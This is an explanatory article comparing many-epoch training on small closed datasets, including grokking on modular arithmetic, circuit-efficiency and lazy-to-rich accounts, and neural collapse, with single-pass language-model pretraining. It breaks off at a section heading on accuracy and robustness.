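# Training for many epochs on small closed datasets versus single-pass pretraining: which effects carry over

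## The two training regimes and how far apart they are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers do this in two quite different ways. In small laboratory experiments, a network with perhaps a few hundred thousand parameters goes over a few thousand examples many times, sometimes for tens of thousands of passes. In the pretraining of large language models, a network with billions of parameters learns to predict the next word by going through trillions of words about once. Many ideas about how networks learn come from the small experiments, because they take little compute and are easy to analyze. Whether those ideas apply to language models depends partly on how different the two regimes are, and they differ in more than the number of passes.

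### The parts of a training run

A network trains on a set of examples called the training set. Researchers keep back other examples, the held-out set, to test the network on cases it could not have memorized. At each update step of training, the program draws a small group of examples, called a batch, runs the network on it and computes a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the right answers. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The optimizer, the rule for making updates, then changes every parameter slightly in a direction that should lower the loss.

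An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and an exposure is one use of a particular example in training. After ten epochs, every example has had ten exposures, whereas in single-pass training each example has only one. A closed dataset is a fixed training set that the program reuses until training stops. It is often a fraction of a small, finite set of possible examples.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, write the standard accounting like this:

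test error = training error + (test error − training error)

The bracketed term is the generalization gap. A network interpolates when it fits every training example, so that its training error is zero. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the decomposition is then no longer useful, because the gap equals the test error.

Weight decay, finally, shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. For AdamW, the dominant optimizer in language-model pretraining, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give an update of the form

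θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η uₜ

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate (the size of a step), λ for the weight decay and uₜ for a direction computed from recent batches. The factor (1 − ηλ) hits everything already stored in the parameters. Whatever one update contributes therefore fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, unless later updates put it back.

### A fresh batch is a held-out sample until the update

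In single-pass training, the parameters just before update t have been trained on batches 1 to t − 1 but not on batch t. Batch t is therefore a held-out sample from the same source as the others, so its loss, which the program must compute anyway for the update, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data.

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, states the condition precisely: given the process that generates the data, the batch must be independent of the current parameters. Then

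E[loss on batch t | wₜ] = expected loss of wₜ on new data

with wₜ for the parameters at step t. The size of the network does not enter into it. A network large enough to memorize its whole corpus would show no gap on this measure either, as long as no example came back. (Near-copies of a document in web text do break the independence, to a degree that depends on the corpus.)

In a second epoch, the parameters are no longer independent of the training examples, because earlier updates used the same examples. The optimization target also changes. On a fixed finite dataset, the loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the one answer recorded for each training input, even if the correct answer is really uncertain. With fresh samples, the model minimizes the loss by predicting the true probabilities.

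People who train language models use training loss to estimate test loss when the data doesn't repeat. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, uses smoothed training loss in place of test loss because its runs consumed fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the corpus contained. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) checked this directly and found that smoothed training loss matched validation loss to within roughly the sampling error of the validation loss.

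In a single-pass run, the two curves would coincide even if the network had memorized a lot, so a small gap between them is not evidence that it has memorized little.

### The gap that one can still measure afterwards

The argument applies only to the loss before the update. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, reports how single updates affected networks learning to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The loss fell far more on the batch used for the update than on the whole training set or the test set, where it changed by about the same amount. Measuring how long this gap between the batch and other data lasts requires scoring old text again.

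In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats. At several checkpoints, they compared the model's loss on text from earlier in the run with its loss on text still to come. The advantage of used text peaked for text about 0.15 billion tokens back, and most of it had disappeared somewhere between 1 and 5 billion tokens back. The advantage followed the same curve at checkpoints from 20 to 500 billion tokens. So by the end of the run, only about the last 1 percent of the training text had noticeably lower loss than unseen text.

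Bergsma and colleagues took finished models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on its own training batches, in the order it had seen them. Loss on early batches was similar to loss on unseen text, and loss on later batches was lower. The batches with the lowest loss often came before the end of training, because a learning rate that falls towards zero gives the last batches little influence. The drop in loss was smaller in runs with more tokens per parameter.

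The loss on used text can also be higher than the loss on new text. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed learning problems in which a single pass brings the loss on new data close to the best possible, while the loss on the training examples stays higher by a constant amount. Each step moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on examples already used, and no later example reverses the change. The problems need a number of dimensions exponential in the number of examples, so they show that the effect is possible but provide little evidence about language models. They do rule out any general theorem that a single pass must leave the network with a good fit to its training set.

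### Modular division, counted in epochs

The best-known many-epoch experiment is in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). Its most dramatic run used division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, one more than a full turn. There are 97 choices for x and 96 for y, since y cannot be zero, which gives 9,312 equations. The network trained on half of them, 4,656, and the other half was held out.

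With 4,656 training examples and batches of 512, an epoch takes about 9.1 updates. The budget was a million updates, or about 110,000 epochs. Training accuracy was close to perfect before update 1,000, within about 110 epochs. Held-out accuracy changed very little until about update 100,000, or epoch 11,000, and approached 100 percent only near the end of the budget. Generalization that begins long after the network has fitted its training examples is called grokking.

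Power and colleagues chose extreme settings for this run to show how late generalization can begin. They turned weight decay off and raised the update budget, whereas most of their other runs used a weight decay of 1 and a budget of 100,000 updates. They report a delay of a factor of 1,000, although the round numbers above give a factor of about 100. The larger factor would fit if training accuracy was already near its ceiling around update 100, when the held-out loss starts to climb.

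### A documented language model beside it

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open language models, gives the token counts and the repetition policy in unusual detail. The 7-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 9.31 trillion. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is about 1.5 million updates, so the language model and the division network received roughly the same number of updates, but the data in those updates differed.

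| | Division modulo 97 | Olmo 3 7B, pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 400,000 | 7 billion |
| Training data | 4,656 equations of 5 tokens | a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Updates | 1 million | about 1.5 million |
| Exposures per example | about 110,000 | one to about seven |
| Tokens per parameter, repeats included | about 6,400 | about 850 |

One epoch over this mix still repeats some text, because the mix itself contains copies. The developers first removed duplicates, then deliberately repeated text they judged to be good. They capped the best web text at seven copies and avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times. On average, code appears about three times (137 billion tokens in the pool became 409 billion in the mix) and mathematical web pages about four and a half times. This is therefore not strictly single-pass training, but 110,000 exposures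 is still more than 15,000 times as many as seven.

### Three things people mean by "overtrained"

The last row of the table gives training tokens per parameter. By this measure, the division network trained several times longer than the language model, and both trained far longer than Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. People would call both runs "overtrained", but in different senses.

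One meaning of "overfitting" is that a model has trained on the same examples too many times. The usual symptom is that held-out loss rises while training loss keeps falling. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) note that the term is overloaded and define it by this symptom. The division run meets their definition from about update 100 to update 100,000, but not after that.

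Training for many epochs can also mean training past zero error, which researchers call the terminal phase. A high epoch count does not guarantee reaching this phase, since a network too small to fit its data never will. Reaching it does not guarantee late generalization either. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, memorized the training equations but never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95 percent of the possible equations. A language model training on fresh text cannot reach the terminal phase, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one.

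In language-model work, "overtraining" most often means training a small model on many more tokens per parameter than would make the best use of the computing budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The extra text is fresh, so no repetition is required. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Some models exceed that. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 36 trillion training tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, or 4,500 per parameter.

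The meanings of "overtrained" can even conflict. When Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to 200 million tokens, their best-tuned 300-million-parameter model went through them 16 times. That is a lot of epochs for a language model, but only about 11 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, which is roughly half the Chinchilla ratio. A finding about "overtrained" models is hard to use without knowing which of the three quantities the experimenters changed.

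### How the number of epochs fell, and why it is rising

Early language models belonged to the many-epoch world, if modestly. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, collected the figures: 100 epochs for GPT, 40 for BERT, 70 to 120 for the Sparse Transformer. For GPT-2 the table reads "not reported (20 or 100)". (Charton and Kempe give a plain 20, which is best read as a guess.)

Komatsuzaki thought repeating data was wasteful, since web text was plentiful and computing power was limited. In the main test, a model of 45 million parameters trained for 65,000 updates, either on 45 million tokens ten times over or on 450 million tokens once. The single-pass run matched the ten-epoch run's best loss after only 20,000 updates. Dropout, a regularizer that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, only slowed the single-pass run.

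Practice also moved toward single-pass training. Charton and Kempe report that distinct training text grew from under 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 to 300 billion for GPT-3, 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla and the first Llama, and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, while most examples came to be used only once. According to Zuo and colleagues, most large language models before 2024 trained for one epoch, and developers have since gone back to reusing their higher-quality text.

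Pretraining will have to repeat data once developers run out of new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. If developers split the extra compute evenly between larger models and more tokens, the demand for tokens doubles every year while the supply barely grows.

For smaller languages, unique text ran out some time ago. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained for about 42 billion tokens on about 20.1 billion unique ones, or a little over two epochs. The first training phase of the Latin model in *LAMB* (2026) lasted about 70.6 billion tokens, or five epochs. Its corpus included some of the passages with the best vocabulary coverage twice, so the model was trained on those about ten times. These counts are still closer to one than to GPT's 100, and far below 110,000.

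### Differences that have nothing to do with repetition

If an effect shows up in modular division and not in a language model, repetition is only one suspect.

The two regimes also differ in model size relative to data. The division network had about 86 parameters for every training equation. Its training answers total about 31,000 bits (4,656 answers at log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits each), or less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the network can store its training set outright. Olmo 3 7B's seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the web text in the pool takes up 36.5 terabytes, about 2,600 times as much. Compression would narrow that gap but not close it, so the model can store only a small part of the text.

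The labels also differ. Each division problem has exactly one correct answer, so a network is right to become completely certain about its training equations. Text is statistically noisy because the same opening words can continue in many ways, so a network should not be completely certain about the one continuation it saw in the corpus.

The two regimes also differ in regularization. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed for generalization, compared with most other interventions, and they usually set it to 1. According to Kim and colleagues, the customary value in pretraining is 0.1. The effect of an update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. In the division experiments, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 give about 1,000 steps, during which every equation returns about 110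 times. At Olmo 3 7B's peak learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 would give about 33,000 steps, or about 2 percent of the run, but most of the text would never be repeated to renew its effect.

The regimes also differ in how many tasks the network learns. Modular division is one rule, and the held-out equations come from the same small table as the training equations, with the same 97 symbols. When Power and colleagues trained on a larger fraction of the table, training and held-out accuracy rose more nearly together, although the network still went over the same equations many times. So heavy repetition alone does not produce the delay in held-out accuracy. A language model learns a very large number of skills and facts at once, some common in the corpus and some rare, and a sudden change in any one of them can be invisible in its average loss.

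Repetition is also hard to isolate because it depends on two quantities. Charton and Kempe distinguish the training budget, the total number of examples processed, from the data budget, the number of distinct examples. The average number of exposures per example is the training budget divided by the data budget. Adding epochs over a fixed dataset therefore also adds updates, while repeating examples more often with the number of updates fixed means using fewer distinct ones. Both designs are legitimate, but they test different things and can lead to opposite conclusions about whether repetition helps the same network.

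## Delayed generalization in small closed datasets

The modular-division run is the most extreme of many cases in which small networks fitted their training equations long before they could answer new ones. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several explanations and tested them by changing the amount of data, the weight decay or the starting weights. The results show fairly precisely the conditions under which the delay appears, some of which cannot hold in single-pass training.

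### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained networks on about a dozen operations that take two inputs and give one output. Most were formulas modulo 97, such as x + y, x² + y² or x³ + xy. The others combined permutations of five objects (the group S5). There are 120 such permutations, so the full table for each of these operations contains 14,400 equations. Each number or permutation had its own arbitrary symbol, with no digits shown, so the network had to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone.

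The network was a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture that language models use. Most runs used AdamW, but the division run with the reported thousandfold delay used Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay. So grokking does not strictly require weight decay.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In the S5 task, when the training set was around 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to reach 99 percent held-out accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. If that rate holds across the range, a network trained on 25 percent of the table needs five to eight times as long as one trained on 30 percent. The time needed to fit the training equations hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Long delays were typical only near the smallest training set from which the network could generalize within the training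 budget.

Symmetric operations such as x + y tended to need less data to generalize than similar operations where order matters, such as x − y. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount, which makes sense because the network is given only arbitrary symbols. Without zero, division modulo 97 has the same table as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

Power and colleagues also compared optimizers on S5. Weight decay helped most, and noise in the updates, such as from small batches, helped somewhat. When trained on a large enough share of the table, some networks generalized without weight decay or noise. So on these tasks, regularization mainly lowers the amount of data a network needs.

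In a plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the symbols lay around a circle. The circle was a clue to what the network had learned, and researchers later worked out the whole calculation.

### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113. The training set held 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. They trained for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. The network fitted its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs.

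The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps.

1. The network turns each input into a point on a circle, storing cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. It multiplies these values to get the position of the sum, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

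   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from the values in step 2 and the fixed values cos(wc) and sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, because a multiple of 113 is a whole number of turns.

A single value of k does not reliably separate the right answer from wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 0.998, almost the same as the right one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores about −0.99. The main network in the study used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. Only the right answer scored high on all five, so it had the highest total. Networks with other random starting weights used different values of k but the same method.

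The evidence for this reading is strong, because Nanda and colleagues tested it by removing parts of the calculation. The loss fell by 70 percent when they deleted everything in the network's outputs except the components for the five values of k, and it rose considerably when they deleted any one of those five. When they removed the directions in the network's last hidden layer that carry these waves, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give.

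### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they used two measures to look for it at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies (the values of k) remain in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric method gets better. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could do by memory alone.

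Training went through three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fell, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The network was storing answers and not yet using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss were both flat, so the ordinary curves showed nothing. But excluded loss was rising and restricted loss had started to fall, which means that the network was gradually replacing stored answers with the trigonometric method. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation.) The sum of the squared weights fell throughout.
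- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss dropped suddenly and the sum of squared weights fell sharply, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

The network had largely learned the rule before its test accuracy rose. The stored answers were harmless on the training pairs, but on new pairs they added wrong scores to the right ones from the trigonometric method. Test accuracy jumped when those wrong scores became too small to change the network's answers.

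Computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards but not to predict when one will happen. Both measures are also specific to this task, so researchers can't compute them directly for a language model.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Weight decay acts on all the weights, so why does it remove the memorized answers and leave the rule? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an answer based on cost. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. To do that it has to raise the score of the right answer, which usually takes larger weights. The total loss also includes a penalty for large weights:

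total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training set, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

This explanation of the delay requires three conditions: the network must have both a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit, the generalizing circuit must be more efficient, and the network must learn it more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating just two lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. With all three conditions, test loss fell late. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened equally fast, there was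 no delay.

A network that has learned the rule already answers a new example correctly, so adding that example to the training set doesn't require larger weights. A network that memorizes needs larger weights to store it. The weights needed for memorizing therefore grow with the number of examples, while those needed for the rule stay the same size. With very few examples, memorizing needs smaller weights than the rule does, but this reverses as the dataset grows. The critical dataset size is the point at which both need weights of the same size.

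To test this, Varma and colleagues compared networks that only memorized with networks that only used the rule. They trained the memorizing networks on random labels. They trained the others on large datasets and checked that over 95 percent of the output came from the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, and the others did not. Results varied a lot between random starts, however, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some networks that used the rule.

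The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported.

If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution and the network should lose the rule. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Test accuracy dropped from high to low over a narrow range of subset sizes. The networks lost the rule after examples were only removed, whereas networks often lose old skills when they train on new material. Final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength does not change which solution is more efficient.

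Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and only partly generalize. The theory allows this "semi-grokking" but does not require it. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended in partial generalization. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55 percent accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100 percent.

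Those run lengths are a reason to be cautious about claims that a network "never" generalizes. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization with 10 or 20 percent of the pairs, delayed generalization with 30 to 50 percent, and immediate generalization with 60 percent or more. But 20 percent is about 2,550 pairs, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs, some of which did eventually generalize, so 40,000 epochs may have been too few.

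The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70 percent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Still, the theory predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it, which is better evidence than explaining a result that was already known.

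### Large initial weights

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay by the size of the weights, without reference to circuits. Suppose one fixes the overall size of the weights, trains the network as well as possible at that size, and repeats this for many sizes. Plotted against weight size, training loss forms an L: it is high for very small weights, then drops and stays near zero. Test loss forms a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate size.

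A network that starts with weights that are too large quickly finds a way to fit its training set. The training loss then gives it almost no reason to move, and only weight decay slowly brings the weights down to the size at which test loss is low. If w₀ is the starting size and w* the best one, the wait is roughly

t ≈ ln(w₀/w*) / (ηλ) updates

where η is again the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to weight decay. Liu and colleagues found this relationship in the modular-addition transformer over about two orders of magnitude.

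Researchers could also create delays in tasks that normally have none. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, networks usually generalize early. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 images and multiplied the initial weights, the network fitted the images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. The delay was weaker for film reviews. With 1,000 examples and initial weights multiplied by six, the network fitted the reviews within 100 updates and began to generalize at around 1,000. Both the smaller training set and the larger weights mattered. With the full set of reviews, the training and test curves had similar shapes, and larger weights could not produce grokking by this mechanism.

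When the weights of a modular-addition transformer were held at 0.8 times their usual initial size throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

The simple formula cannot fully explain modular addition. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 updates. The network of Nanda and colleagues spent about 8,000 updates in circuit formation, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink the weights to almost nothing. The second part of Liu and colleagues' account helps explain why this phase lasts so long. Once the weights are so small that shrinking them further would raise the training loss, the network moves slowly along that boundary and gradually improves its internal representation of the numbers.

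This also explains why arithmetic tasks show a delay with ordinary initial weights. For addition modulo p, a network with a poor representation of the numbers has to learn about p² separate cases, which takes large weights, while a good representation reduces this to about p cases. Raw MNIST images are already a decent representation, so the network has less to discover after fitting its training set.

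### From fixed features to learned features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues found runs that grokked with no weight decay while the weights grew. Neither a penalty on large weights nor a slow return to smaller weights can explain the delayed generalization in these runs.

Their account starts from the fact that a network can fit data in two ways. In lazy training, the parameters w stay so close to their initial values w₀ that the output is nearly a linear function of the change:

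f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) describes how the output for input x responds to each parameter. In lazy training, it acts as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much weight each feature gets. In rich training, the features also change to suit the task. On this account, grokking happens when a network first fits its training set with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

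Kumar and colleagues analyzed a small network that has to learn y = ½(β · x)², where x has D dimensions and β is a fixed direction. Learning this function takes on the order of D² examples with the network's initial features, but only on the order of D if the network learns new features. When the number of training examples is between these two, the network can fit them with its initial features without making good predictions on new examples, while learned features allow it to do both.

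They name three conditions for a delay:

- The initial features suit the task poorly.
- Training starts out lazy.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough for training and test loss to separate.

The last condition matters most for comparing the two training regimes. In Kumar and colleagues' equations, the leading term of the gap between test and training loss is divided by the number of examples per dimension, so it vanishes with unlimited data. They state that grokking is impossible in that limit.

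Researchers tested the role of lazy training by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant makes training lazier, because a small change in the parameters is then enough to fit the data. In both a small network and a transformer trained on modular addition, raising the constant lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it removed the delay. Changing the constant had the same effect on MNIST, even though the size of the initial weights stayed the same. This suggests another explanation for the results in *Omnigrok*, which is that large initial weights may delay generalization because they make training lazy.

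### Which account covers runs without weight decay

Of these accounts, only the lazy-to-rich one directly explains grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account relies on weight decay and is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent inherently tends toward efficient solutions, which would act like a weaker form of weight decay. Liu and colleagues' account also requires some hidden regularization, because their network for predicting a molecular property grokked with weight decay set to zero.

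That does not settle what happened in the original division run. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated their effect without weight decay in simpler networks, and they say the role of optimizers such as Adam remains poorly understood. Adam can produce sudden spikes in the loss late in training, which some researchers think help a network leave a memorized solution. Numerical errors that arise after the network reaches perfect training accuracy also complicate such runs.

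Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they removed weight decay, and the trigonometric method did not seem to form at all. Grokking still occurred when they replaced weight decay with dropout, but not when they replaced it with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This does not necessarily contradict the division run, because the set-ups differ. Power and colleagues used half the table and small, noisy batches, and their network showed very little generalization before update 100,000, so a run of 40,000 updates would have ended too early to show it.

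The accounts agree that the network can reach a poor solution quickly and a good one slowly, and that something keeps changing the network after it has fitted the training set. They disagree about what causes this later change, and the cause may well differ between experiments.

### Delays without a neural network

Much simpler models can show the same curves. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced a delay with linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They gave the model one useful input, three misleading ones computed from it, and only two training examples. The useful input's weight started close to zero and the others at 0.9. Training accuracy was well ahead of validation accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and the two were similar by about epoch 2,000. Miller and colleagues admit that the set-up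 is very contrived, but it shows that a delay doesn't require layers or circuits.

Gaussian processes gave a more natural example. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, and it has a few adjustable settings, such as how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Several of these models grokked from ordinary starting values. One model had only two settings, so the researchers could plot the whole path of training. They tried three starting points, and generalization was delayed only from the one where the model already fitted its data in an unnecessarily complex way.

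Removing the penalty on complexity eliminated the delay in the linear model and the Gaussian-process classifiers. This fits the idea that a penalty slowly moves the model from a complex solution to a simple one. In neural networks, adding random, irrelevant inputs lengthened the delay roughly exponentially with the number of inputs added. This is plausible because each added input gives the model another way to fit the training set by coincidence.

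Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) proved in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* that generalization can be delayed even in a linear model trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay, whatever the initial weights. Their model separates two classes with a flat boundary whose position depends on a weight vector and a constant called the bias. In their setting, the best boundary has a bias of zero.

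At first all the training examples influence the bias, but later only those closest to the boundary matter. If most of those belong to one class, they push the bias away from zero, and the boundary gets worse even though the model still classifies every training example correctly. But the boundary's position depends on the bias relative to the size of the weight vector. Because the weight vector keeps growing while the bias stays bounded, this ratio eventually falls to zero. It falls slowly because the weight vector grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

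The linear model has no memorizing circuits and learns no features, so neither circuit efficiency nor the lazy-to-rich account applies to it. A delayed test curve is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism inside a network. The linear model and the transformer each train on a fixed dataset whose chance properties, such as which examples lie near the boundary, influence training long after the model has fitted the data.

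### A second descent in image classifiers

Image classifiers can show a milder late improvement called epoch-wise double descent. During training, test error falls, then rises as the network fits the peculiarities of its training set, including any wrong labels, and then falls again. Power and colleagues saw a similar second descent in the held-out loss of the division run.

Delayed generalization differs from ordinary overfitting mostly in degree. An image classifier has usually learned much of its task before its test error starts to rise, whereas the division network answered new equations hardly better than chance until very late in training. Both effects require training loss and held-out loss to move in different directions, which cannot happen when every batch contains new data.

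### Conditions for the delay

Delayed generalization, or grokking, can occur when a network fits its training set without learning the general rule and then keeps training on the same examples. Single-pass training removes these conditions because it doesn't repeat examples. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared on three other small tasks when they supplied new examples at every step. Language-model pretraining can therefore show grokking only if some text is repeated or the term is defined more loosely.

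A network trained on fresh examples can still train for a long time before abruptly learning a rule, but its training and held-out performance improve together.

| Condition | Evidence | In single-pass training |
|---|---|---|
| The program reuses a fixed set of examples | All the experiments above | **Gone** |
| The set is small enough for training and held-out loss to separate | Nanda and colleagues saw no delay with 60 percent or more of the pairs; Kumar and colleagues derive the condition | **Gone**, however few examples the network has seen |
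| Training continues long after the network has fitted the set | Delays of thousands to millions of epochs | **Gone**, because there is no fixed set to finish fitting |
| The examples are numerous enough to favor the rule | The critical size of Varma and colleagues | Remains, and a large corpus meets it easily for common patterns |
| The network finds the general solution more slowly than a memorizing or poorly generalizing one | Circuit formation; poorly suited initial features | Remains, and can delay learning on both curves at once |
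| Training starts with large weights or a large output scale | Liu and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues | Can remain, depending on the set-up |
| Something keeps changing the model after the fit, such as weight decay or feature learning | Removing weight decay stopped grokking in some set-ups but not in others | Remains, but new examples also push the network toward the rule |

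## Training past zero error: neural collapse and other late effects

Researchers have reported several effects, including grokking, in the terminal phase of training, which begins when a network reaches zero training error. The features inside a classifier settle into a symmetric pattern, rounding errors can stop learning, and some networks lose part of their ability to generalize in very long runs. Language models don't reach zero error in pretraining, but researchers have still looked for the symmetric pattern in them.

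### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers far past zero error. They used three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven standard image collections, ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs. Every class had the same number of training images. They did not augment the images, so each network trained on exactly the same pictures 350 times, or 300 times for ImageNet. Because these collections contain a few mislabeled images, which can keep a network just short of perfect accuracy, they defined the terminal phase as starting at 99.9 percent training accuracy (99.6 percent for ImageNet).

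Their measurements concern the last layer. A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. It then gives each class c a score, ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c, where w_c is a vector of weights for that class and b_c is a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of the training images in class c, μ_G the average over all classes, and C the number of classes. As training continued, four things happened together, and Papyan and colleagues named the combination neural collapse:

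1. The features of each class shrink to a single point. If Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, then

   Σ_W → 0

2. Seen from μ_G, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle. For every pair of different classes c and c′,

   ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0

   cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1)

3. The weight vectors line up with the class means. If W has the vectors w_c as rows and M has the vectors μ_c − μ_G as columns, then

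   Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0

4. The classifier comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest:

   argmax_c (⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖

For the first property, they measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a network could not pass the test just by making all its features smaller. They also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two. If the features have fully collapsed into the symmetric arrangement, gradient descent on those features approaches a classifier that has weights along the class means and picks the class with the nearest mean.

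With three classes, −1/(C − 1) is −1/2, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean, for example

μ₁ = (1, 0), μ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), μ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The weight vectors point in the same three directions and all have the same length, a. Every training image of class 1 has the features (1, 0), so its three scores are a, −a/2 and −a/2, and the correct class scores 1.5a higher than the other two. The classes are equally far apart regardless of how similar they are. If they were cats, dogs and trucks, cats would be as far from dogs as from trucks.

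### Gains in accuracy and robustness

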